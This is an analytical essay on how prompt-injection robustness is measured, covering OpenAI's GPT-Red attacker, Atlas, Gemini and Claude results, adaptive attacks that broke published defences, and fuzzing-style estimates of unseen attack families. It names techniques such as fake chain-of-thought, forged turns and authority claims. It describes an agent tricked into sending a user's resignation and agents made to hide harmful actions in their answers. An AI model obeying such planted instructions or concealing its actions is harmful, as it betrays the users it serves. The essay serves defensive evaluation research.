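These are substantial tests, and the coding result is especially useful because developers often deploy agents in settings that their training did not include. Some test cases were ambiguous or wrongly scored, so even a perfect defender might not have reached 100%. But none of the five tests withheld an attack family. The paper's text describes splitting the material by strength, dataset and domain, although a caption mentions withheld "classes" of attack. An attack that imitates a tool's output could therefore appear in the training half and, slightly improved, in the test half.

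The split by strength may also be less demanding than it looks. OpenAI measured each attack's success over several trials and put the top half in the test. Suppose every attack truly works half the time and gets four trials. By luck alone, the top half would average 69% success and the bottom half 31%. More trials would shrink this gap, but OpenAI doesn't report how many it ran. An attack can also score well because its scenario is easy for attackers.

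The human attacks were static and written for other models, so the fact that none succeeded does not show how well people would do if they could adapt to GPT-5.6. The figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared with the 84% of scenarios that GPT-Red broke on GPT-5.1.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives later figures for the model's three variants: 3.77% for Sol (the most capable), 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. It notes that the figures measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. For direct injections, GPT-Red succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

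The average success rate per attempt is a poor measure of the danger from an attacker who can reuse successful attacks. At a 3.77% success rate, a thousand attempts would produce about 38 successes. The attacker could then send those 38 texts to thousands of users, though a text that worked once might not work every time.

### A family that the loop found for itself

The largest improvement was against an attack called fake chain-of-thought. Reasoning models generate private reasoning before they answer or act. The attacker plants text that imitates this reasoning so that the defending model treats it as its own. On a set of direct injections of this kind, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

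An early version of GPT-Red discovered this family, and the test attacks came from a training run that specialised in it. The result shows that an automated training loop can find a serious weakness and that further training can nearly eliminate it. It can't show that GPT-5.6 resists families missing from its training, because this one was already known and the programme was producing attacks of this kind.

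Wallace and colleagues report that other researchers independently found the fake chain-of-thought attack at about the same time as OpenAI's automated attacker. This is some evidence that an automated attacker can anticipate attacks from outsiders. But the attack emerged only late in training, after simpler ones such as pretending to override the system's instructions. If OpenAI had ended the run earlier, it might have missed the whole family, even though its attacker would have looked productive. There may be other families that a longer run would have found.

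A low average failure rate can also hide a higher rate for one attack family. GPT-5.6 still failed on 4.1% of the fake chain-of-thought test, about 80 times the 0.05% failure rate OpenAI reports for GPT-Red's direct injections as a whole. The two tests use different attacks, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but anyone relying on the 0.05% figure would underestimate the risk from fake chain-of-thought attacks.

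It is also unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several releases apart and differ in much more than injection training. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the post. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have to retrain GPT-5.6 without those attacks, which would be very expensive. The controlled runs on a smaller defender are a reasonable substitute, but most of their test attacks also came from OpenAI's own attackers.

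OpenAI says the extra robustness did not reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. The post offers only qualitative support for this and gives no task completion rates, so readers can't make the three-part comparison that was possible for the smaller loops.

### A smaller gain against a different attacker

If GPT-5.6 had learned to recognise injections in general, the improvement should also appear when someone else supplies the attacks. Schneier reproduces results from an indirect-injection benchmark that include this check. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. But in OpenAI's repeat of the competition, the attack success rate fell with every release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6.

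The two sets of results conflict about the trend, but not in their absolute levels. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 44% of the time, well above 20%. The remaining failures on the outside benchmark can't all be impossible cases, because the rate for Claude Opus 5 was 2.0%.

One explanation is that GPT-5.6 learned to resist the kinds of attack used by GPT-Red and its predecessors more than it learned to resist injection in general. The order of the variants fits this, since Sol had the highest attack success rate of the three in OpenAI's tests but was the most robust on the outside benchmark. However, the variants differed by less than one percentage point in OpenAI's tests, so the reversal might be noise. The two groups of testers may also have used different reasoning settings or safeguards. The outside comparison appears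 to come from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and whose own models came out best. Even so, it is the only one of these results in which GPT-5.6 was tested against adaptive attacks that OpenAI had not designed, and it is the least favorable to GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, so its developers would expect weaker results there. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a set of August updates, reports that new versions of Sol and Luna did about as well as recent predecessors against jailbreaks that adapted over several turns. This would fit if the gains were limited to attacks similar to those in training. But the August versions are different models from the July ones, the test used their lowest reasoning settings, and OpenAI calls the results directional rather than definitive.

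The same document shows why a test on known attacks would not have helped. GPT-5.3 Instant had already resisted 99.8% of a set of known injections through connected services such as email, so the test could measure almost no improvement in the August version of Sol, which resisted 100%.

### Patching Atlas as new families turn up

OpenAI has also run a loop with no fixed end. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects Atlas's browser agent, which reads pages and clicks, types and navigates for the user. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to plant instructions that lead the agent to take complex harmful actions, sometimes over hundreds of steps. The attacker sends each draft attack to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to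 outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

In one scenario, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

When the attacker finds a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains an updated agent on them, prioritizing those that still succeed. It also uses the attack records to improve monitoring, the agent's written instructions and other safeguards around the model. It can use attacks by real adversaries in the same way. OpenAI updated Atlas in December 2025 after such a discovery, and says that some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

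Each such discovery is strong evidence that earlier training had a gap, but much weaker evidence of how many gaps remain. A loop might regularly find new families because it searches well or because many exist. OpenAI published no success rates, so readers can't tell whether an update blocked a whole family or only the examples used in training. Prioritizing current failures also risks the forgetting described in the previous section, unless the training keeps older attacks.

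OpenAI claims no guarantee. It expects adversaries to keep adapting and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated aim is to find attacks before outsiders do and make them more costly, which an adversarial training loop could achieve without covering every attack family. The relevant measures for that aim would be how often OpenAI finds a new family before anyone uses it and how long each fix takes.

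### Gaps that Google and Anthropic found

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, published in May 2025, describes how Google hardened Gemini. Google DeepMind says it automated the search for weaknesses partly because finding them by hand is slow. According to SecurityWeek, Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on generated attacks that targeted sensitive information. A model trained this way might learn to refuse instructions to reveal private data but still obey one to delete a file or place an order. An attacker could then reuse the same technique with a different goal, and a test limited to data theft would not detect the problem.

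Drawing on the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, a model announced in September 2026, Damianakis and Psounis say that Google has since started rewarding its attacker for finding a new kind of manipulation instead of a new wording. The smaller experiments suggested this remedy. Google has not published its list of techniques or any coverage figures, so nobody outside the company can check how well the reward works.

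The Gemini 3.8 Flash results described at the start come from the same report, and they give a minimum for how much the general attacker missed. The attacker confined to forging conversation turns broke 64% of the scenarios, so at least 64% were breakable, but the general attacker broke only 40%. It therefore missed at least 24 of every 64 breakable scenarios, or 37.5%. Testers learned this only because they ran the forging technique separately. If GPT-Red misses attacks in a similar way, its success rate of under 4% also underestimates what a determined attacker could do.

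Damianakis and Psounis report, citing the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that Anthropic found a problem in early snapshots of the model. After training to spot injections in tool output, the snapshots became more likely to obey instructions hidden in text pasted by the user. For example, a user might paste a suspicious email into the chat and ask for a summary, which makes the attacker's words part of the user's own message.

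A plausible explanation is that the model learned where attacks had appeared during training instead of what made them attacks. If every injection arrives in a tool result, the model can earn the reward by treating all tool results as suspect, and it may become more likely to follow instructions in the user's message. Whatever the cause, the training made the model more vulnerable to injections in pasted text. An evaluation that used only tool results would have recorded an improvement. Anthropic noticed the problem because it also tested pasted text, but it could not have found a similar problem in a channel that nobody had thought to test.

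Its other results vary widely with the setting. On the benchmark that Schneier reproduces, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 0.5% of the time. When the model ran as a browser agent without extra safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat. Adding the safeguards reduced that to 0.5%. This drop reflects protection around the model, so a low rate for a finished product is weak evidence about what the training covered. The rates without safeguards are better evidence, and they fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

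### What a private test can establish

Reports of failure are the most reliable part of these records. A single working attack proves that a weakness exists, however the attacks were sampled, and a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. Examples include the forged-turn result for Gemini, the pasted-text problem in Claude and the resignation email in Atlas.

Reports of success depend on choices that outsiders can't inspect. The developer writes the scenarios, trains the attacker, sets the number of attempts and decides which tests to publish, and can change any of these between releases. VentureBeat found that the GPT-5.5 system card covered injection in a single section, on known attacks against connected services. The GPT-Red results that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 a few months later are far more informative, but readers can't follow the same test from one OpenAI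 system card to the next.

A large search does not necessarily cover many kinds of attack. In the original system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. This serious effort makes it less likely that an easy jailbreak remains within reach of that search, but an automated attacker could run for the same number of hours and try only two techniques.

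The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model that succeeded GPT-5.6 as OpenAI's flagship, describes a similar limit for alignment tests. OpenAI added in a September revision that the absence of observed failures in these tests does not establish reliability across settings. The tests concern the model's own conduct, not prompt injection, but the reasoning applies equally to both.

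Developers have good reason to keep working attacks private, since publishing them would help attackers. They could still publish the number of attempts and successes for each technique, and how often the agent finished the user's task. They could also let an outside group attack the model with methods the developers have not seen.

OpenAI could test coverage directly with what it already has. It could train one copy of a small defender on data with every fake chain-of-thought attack removed, train a second copy with those attacks included, and compare both with the untrained model. The attack is already public, so OpenAI could report the three success rates without revealing anything dangerous. The comparison would show how well training on the rest of GPT-Red's attacks protects against a family that almost always succeeded against GPT-5.1.

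## Attacks built against finished defences

Outsiders can study a finished model or defence and try to break it, though they can't retrain GPT-5.6 with an attack family removed from its training. If a developer claims that no attack in a set $A$ works, one successful attack from $A$ refutes the claim, however many attempts failed first. If every attempt fails, the test shows only that this attacker did not succeed with this budget.

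A successful attack counts against a claim only if it stays within the claim's threat model. An attack that requires the model's weights provides little evidence about what outsiders who can only send emails could do. A single success also can't refute the weaker claim that attacks from a stated source rarely work, because testing that claim requires measuring how often they succeed.

### Twelve defences that had looked secure

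Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had used fixed attacks, or searches that ignored how the defence worked, and had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose the kind of search they thought most likely to beat each defence, ran it with a large computing budget and checked the successes by hand.

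The attacks came from four kinds of search: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, a contest for human attackers, and evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of promising attacks and asks a language model to vary them. All four repeat the same cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them against the defended system, keeping the best and using them to propose more.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | ASR under adaptive attack |
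|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a hidden prompt | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 95% for MELON |

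The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They also depend on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these figures, but did not test this.

Most of these defences were not built through an attacker-defender loop, so their failure is mainly evidence against training on a narrow, fixed set of attacks. Data Sentinel comes closest to a loop, because its developers trained the detector with a min-max objective to detect adaptive injections. The reinforcement-learning attacker evaded the detector by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it.

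The evolutionary search beat these defences, but when the researchers read its attacks quickly, they saw no strategy that was entirely new to the literature or the internet. The defences had resisted particular examples of familiar techniques and then failed against better examples of the same techniques.

### What human attackers added

More than 500 people took part in the contest. For each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one person succeeded. The search broke 69% of them within 800 queries per scenario.

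That lead is partly due to many people attacking each scenario, while the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer. The combined result still matters to a developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, because real systems also face many attackers.

The contest's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. On one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. The detector probably did not help the attackers. More plausibly, different people, with different amounts of practice, attacked the two versions. The paper also lists rates of 0.0% for GPT-5 on a travel scenario, which fits the claim of universal human success only if that scenario was not among the 29 or the rates were rounded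 down.

### How much comes from adapting

An adaptive attacker usually has a bigger budget than a static one, so it is hard to tell how much adapting to the defence helps. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) make a partial comparison in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They optimised one set of attacks against an undefended agent and another against each defence, then ran both sets against the defended agent.

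One defence paraphrases outside text before the agent reads it. Against an agent protected by it and built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attacks succeeded 8% of the time when optimised without the defence and 54% when optimised with it. For a filter that blocks unnatural text, the rate rose from 22% to 61%. The researchers also changed the search algorithm to suit each defence, so the increases reflect both the new algorithm and the feedback from optimising against the defence.

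Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences that Zhan and colleagues tested. One defence fine-tuned the agent on attacks it had already resisted, so the training set excluded every attack known to work. The fine-tuning cut the success rate of plain injections from 56% to 12% on the weaker of their two agents, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than 50% of the time.

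These tests used small models, 100 cases and an attacker with full access to the weights of both the agent and its detectors. Each defence was tested alone, although a developer might combine several.

### Meta-SecAlign against three attackers

Several attackers have since targeted Meta-SecAlign, the trained defence that served as a baseline for the smaller loops. Its developers fine-tuned Llama models on injections in varied positions but used a limited set of attack patterns.

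| Attacker | Version and test | Fixed attacks | Adaptive or trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 70B, AgentDojo | 5% | 96% within 800 queries |
| AutoInject | 70B, hard AgentDojo tasks | 0% to 3% | 22%, with up to 260 queries |
| PISmith | 8B, 13 text benchmarks | 4% to 7% | 87% per attempt, 100% within ten |

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter attacker by reinforcement learning, with two changes to prevent mode collapse. It rewards less predictable output when successes are rare and the attacker starts repeating itself, and it gives each rare success more weight in the next update. Without these changes, the same attacker succeeded on 5% of attempts. An evaluator using the weaker version could easily have concluded that Meta-SecAlign was robust.

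PISmith's attacker trained on only 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, but it also succeeded on the other twelve benchmarks. In this case, the attacker generalised to unfamiliar tasks better than the defence did.

AutoInject, introduced in *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), had much less success against Meta-SecAlign. It rewards its attacker partly for writing an attack that another language model judges more promising than the best so far, so the attacker can learn even when every attempt fails. Its 21.88% success rate is consistent with 7 successes in 32 cases. The evolutionary search reached 96% on a model of the same name, but it had more queries and could read the agent's full output, and AutoInject's test used harder tasks. Each figure depends on the attacker and the test as well as the defence, so none of them alone measures Meta-SecAlign's robustness.

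On AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign's training reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 35% for the original Llama model to 5%, which would stop someone who copies one known attack. But it would barely delay someone who can automate the search, because in the scenarios that the evolutionary search eventually broke, the median number of queries before the first success rose only from 14 to 37.

### When every attempt fails

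Against a strong model, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning may never get started. Suppose it writes $K$ attacks for the same scenario and each has probability $s$ of working. The method learns by comparing successes with failures, so a group of attacks is useful only if it contains both. The probability of that is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

With $s=0.001$ and $K=10$, the attacker learns from only about 1% of groups. If no attack ever works, it learns nothing, and its final success rate of zero reflects its starting point more than the model's weaknesses.

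Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, found that RL-Hammer and PISmith both scored zero against two variants of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, when trained directly against them. The researchers then trained a PISmith attacker against GPT-5-nano, moved it to Luna once it could sometimes succeed there, and finally moved it to Terra. Within ten attempts, the resulting attacker broke 93.8% of test cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra.

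The result depended heavily on the first target. When the attacker started with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, it reached only 1.4% against Luna. Competent researchers could therefore have reported 0%, 1.4% or 93.8% for the same model on the same benchmark.

OpenAI had hardened GPT-5.6 during production training with attacks from GPT-Red, and reported attack success rates of about 3% per attempt for both variants, Luna and Terra. The new attacker succeeded on 69.6% of attempts against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. The two tests used different scenarios, and the new attacker had trained on one of the three task groups in its test. However, it had not trained on shopping, and it still broke 31.7% of Terra's shopping cases within ten attempts.

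The attacks that beat GPT-5.6 may not belong to a new family. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests, most of this attacker's successful attacks contained a claim of authority. If the same is true of the attacks that beat GPT-5.6, then training on a very strong attacker's output left a large gap in a familiar family. Nobody has published a count of the techniques that worked on GPT-5.6.

The trained attacker also worked on six models it had never trained against. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna and 87.1% against a Qwen model hardened with SecOPD, a 2026 defence meant to withstand adaptive injection. An attacker without this training scored zero on both.

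### A public competition and the spread of attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger contest. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and control of a graphical interface. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer.

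The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. The concealment rule lowered these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions on its answer.

Although only a small share of attempts succeeded, contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the main results and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that people were running out of working attacks. But some successes reused known templates. One template, in which the attacker tells the agent that it is inside a simulation, accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, all by one person.

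Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks rarely transferred in the opposite direction, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A training loop that collects attacks by breaking a weak model may therefore do little to improve a strong defender. But 44 attacks is a small sample, and contestants could reuse an attack from one model on the next, which makes it harder to tell where each attack originated.

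*APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that authorise payments, found less transfer. At its intermediate difficulty levels, 83 of 2,809 replayed attacks caused a forbidden payment on at least one of 14 models. Of those, 43 worked on only one model and none on more than five. The two results are compatible because the contest's highest transfer rates came from attacks that had already beaten its most robust model.

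Replayed contest attacks are becoming less useful as a test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that they now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, although the paper's strongest automated attackers still broke the most robust models it tested. The organisers have also kept running the contest, with rounds as recent as August 2026 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), so people can adapt their attacks to newer models.

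### From one attempt to a thousand

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model blocks 99.95% of attempts ($p=0.05\%$), an attacker who makes $k=1{,}000$ independent attempts has a $1-0.9995^{1000}$, or about 39%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the figure. It falls when successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of every hundred and never in the rest. The average success rate is still 0.05%, but an attacker who makes all 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen scenario has only about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker picks a new scenario at random for each attempt, the chance is again 39%, because each attempt has the same 0.05% chance of success.

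In the published results, successful attacks cluster strongly on some cases. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* succeeded on 18.3% of individual attempts against Terra. Ten independent attempts at that rate would break 87% of cases, but the actual figure was 45.0%. PISmith's attacker succeeded on 24% of individual attempts against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo. Ten independent attempts at that rate would break 94% of cases, but the actual figure was 38%. In the contest, Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. Independent attempts with a 0.5% success rate would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but contestants broke 13. They did not spread their efforts evenly, so clustering may explain only part of that gap.

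The chance of at least one success is higher if the attacker learns from failed attempts. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.05% success rate per attempt and, after 500 failures, finds an approach that works 0.5% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then about 94%. In the evolutionary search against undefended GPT-5 Mini, a fixed attack had a measured success rate of 0%, so the formula would give no chance of success for any number of attempts. The search broke 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58 queries in those.

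The 39% figure is probably too high for an attacker who repeats similar attacks on one target, and may be far too low for one who learns from each failure.

### What real attackers lack

Defenders can fairly object that these tests favour the attacker. Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker the model's weights. In the public contest, participants saw the conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which tool call to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call this more permissive than typical real conditions and treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. A real attacker would have to discover those details first. The benchmarks also leave out account suspensions, which could stop a real attacker after many suspicious attempts.

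If each attempt independently had a 0.05% chance of success, monitoring that stopped an attacker after ten attempts instead of a thousand would cut the chance of at least one success from 39% to 0.5%. An attacker with a hundred accounts could still make a thousand attempts, unless the developer could link the accounts. Asking the user to confirm risky actions can also help. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which their benchmark could not accommodate.

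The reply therefore supports claims about how often attacks will cause harm and how many resources they will require. It does not support the claim that training covers an attack family, because a ban limits the number of attempts without removing the weakness. Keeping the defence secret also does not help much if the attacker can learn by trial and error. The evolutionary search succeeded against MELON on a Llama model 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

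Attackers can also develop their attacks on a model other than the target. Chen and colleagues prepared attacks against GPT-5-nano and reused them on other models with the same malicious goal. The attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Practising on another model is therefore an unreliable substitute for attacking the real target, though attackers can run a downloadable model as often as they like without being monitored.

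Account bans work better against jailbreaks than against indirect injection. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime has to use an account, which the developer can close. But an attacker who hides instructions in a web page may never log in to the agent. The suspicious activity then appears in the accounts of users whose agents read the page, so banning those accounts would punish the victims.

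## What fuzzing statistics can say about attacks not yet found

When a search stops finding new attacks, either few are left or the search method can't find the rest. Software testers face the same uncertainty with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Greybox fuzzers also record which code each input runs. They keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them to produce more inputs.

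Running every line of a program does not prove that it has no bugs. If a line divides one number by another, a test that divides 6 by 2 counts as covering that line, but the program still fails when the second number is zero. Similarly, a year of fuzzing without a crash does not rule out a failure on the next input. But the fuzzer's findings so far can help estimate how likely the next input is to trigger new behavior.

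### Treating attack families as species

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) took these estimates from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest catches some species hundreds of times, others once, and many not at all. The number of species caught only once helps estimate how many the sample missed. Böhme treats each input as a captured insect and each path through the code as a species. In an attacker-defender loop, each attack would be an insect and each attack family a species.

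The quantity to estimate is the missing mass, the probability that the next attack belongs to a family not yet observed. Suppose the attacks are independent and each belongs to family $c$ with a fixed probability $p_c$. A family is still unseen after $n$ attacks with probability $(1-p_c)^n$, so the expected missing mass is

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n]=\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^n.$$

Now count the singletons, the families that appear exactly once, in a sample of $n+1$ attacks. The single appearance could come at any of $n+1$ positions, and the other $n$ attacks must all belong to other families. The expected number of singletons is therefore

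$$\mathbb{E}[f_1(n+1)]=(n+1)\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^n=(n+1)\,\mathbb{E}[M_n].$$

One extra attack hardly matters in a large sample, so the missing mass is roughly $f_1/n$. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime work on the German Enigma ciphers. The estimate doesn't require a list of all the families or any assumption about how common each one is.

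In an invented sample of 10,000 independent attacks from 40 families, 12 families appeared once and 6 appeared twice. The estimated missing mass is $12/10{,}000=0.0012$, so about one attack in 833 should belong to a new family. The chance of at least one new family in the next 1,000 attacks would be $1-0.9988^{1000}$, or about 70%.

### Estimating the number of families

The Chao1 estimator, also from ecology, uses the families seen once and twice to estimate how many were never seen. For rare families, let $w_c=(1-p_c)^n$ be the probability that family $c$ stays unseen. The expected numbers seen zero times, once and twice are then approximately

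$$f_0\approx\sum_c w_c,\qquad f_1\approx\sum_c np_c\,w_c,\qquad f_2\approx\sum_c \tfrac{1}{2}(np_c)^2\,w_c.$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that $f_1^2\le 2f_0f_2$, so the unseen families number at least about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. Adding the $S$ families already seen, with a small correction for sample size, gives

$$\hat S=S+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

For the invented sample, the result is $40+144/12$, or about 52 families.

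By this estimate, the attacker has found 77% of the families it can produce, but the families it has found account for 99.88% of its output. Either figure could truthfully be reported as "coverage", but the 77% is more relevant to a claim about unseen families, because a real adversary can choose to use a rare family every time.

Even 52 may be far too low, since the inequality gives only a minimum. If there were a thousand more families, each appearing once in ten million attacks, together they would add about one singleton to a sample of 10,000 attacks and hardly change the estimate.

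For a security claim, the classes must also separate attacks that succeeded from attacks that failed. If false authority fails 300 times and then succeeds, the developer has found a new weakness without seeing a new family. Böhme avoids this problem by defining a species as a path together with whether the program crashed. Attack classes could likewise combine a family with an outcome. The missing mass would then be an upper limit on the chance that the next attack succeeds with a family that has never succeeded before.

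### How uncertain the estimates are

The 0.0012 is an estimate, not a limit. The 2012 paper on optimal discovery gives a bound that holds whatever the probabilities of the families. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$M_n\le\frac{f_1}{n}+(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, the upper limit for the invented sample is $0.0012+0.0505$, or about 0.052, which is 43 times the estimate. Reducing the added margin from 0.0505 to 0.001 would take about 25 million attacks.

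*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) gives a tighter interval for samples that can carry several labels. Its width depends on how many different labels appeared, and 40 is few for a sample of 10,000, so the upper limit falls to about 0.0065. But the underlying model treats labels as independent, and attack techniques often appear together.

When no attack succeeds at all, there is a simpler bound. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

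$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians know as the rule of three. No success in 3,000 independent attempts puts the success rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Applying Good-Turing to the successes alone would give zero, because no successful class has appeared even once.

The attempts have to be independent. If the 3,000 attempts are 100 near-copies of one attack in each of 30 scenarios, and each set of copies succeeds or fails together, there are only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

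A clean result is also weak evidence of a modest improvement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far $n$ clean trials should shift the odds between a higher success rate $p_1$ and a lower one $p_0$:

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

For rates of 0.1% and 0.05% and 3,000 trials, $\Lambda$ is about 0.22, so the clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of only 4.5. Kaur also calculates that for any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from at most 100,000 independent trials favours half that rate over the rate itself by less than a factor of two.

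### Several new techniques in one text

A single attack often combines several techniques, and this inflates the Good-Turing estimate. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) separate three quantities that are easy to confuse: the residual risk $r$, which is the chance that the next input reveals a new bug; the discovery probability $m$, which is the chance that it reaches anything new; and the coverage rate $U$, which is the expected number of new things it reaches. They always satisfy

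$$r\le m\le U.$$

Good-Turing estimates $U$, which can exceed 1 and so may not be a probability. In an example by Lee and Böhme, the hundredth run of a program enters a long, unexplored branch. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, which raises the Good-Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21.

Their remedy builds on an older estimator that counts the samples containing at least one singleton instead of counting the singletons. In the same example, its estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. If the 12 rare labels in the invented data were techniques and all appeared in the same four texts, this method would estimate a discovery probability of 0.0004 instead of 0.0012. On eight real programs, its median error was one-fifth of Good-Turing's.

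### A week spent fuzzing one program

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. The table combines his counts with totals from the Chao1 formula.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million | 973 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 | 5,392 |
| Estimated total paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 | 5,408 |

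After 24 hours, AFL had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach, and Böhme comments that a tester should probably stop there. But by the end of the week, AFL had found about 190 more paths than the total estimated on the first day. The paths it found in the first 24 hours were about 94% of the final estimated total.

That error would be acceptable for deciding how long to run a test that takes little compute. It is more serious for a claim of safety, since the only dangerous path could be among those 190. AFL caused no crashes during the week, but that result covers only the inputs AFL can generate.

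Forecasts also missed a sudden jump in coverage. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but actual coverage was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the way AFL builds new inputs from earlier finds. GPT-Red's late discovery of the fake chain-of-thought attack may have been a similar jump.

Böhme's wider tests covered six programs and 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though AFL's inputs were not independent.

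### When the attacker learns

The Good-Turing derivation assumes that every $p_c$ is fixed. A greybox fuzzer changes these probabilities as it learns, so a bug that was nearly impossible to trigger in the first hour may be easy to trigger on the second day. Researchers call the resulting estimation error adaptive bias. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for non-learning fuzzers substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

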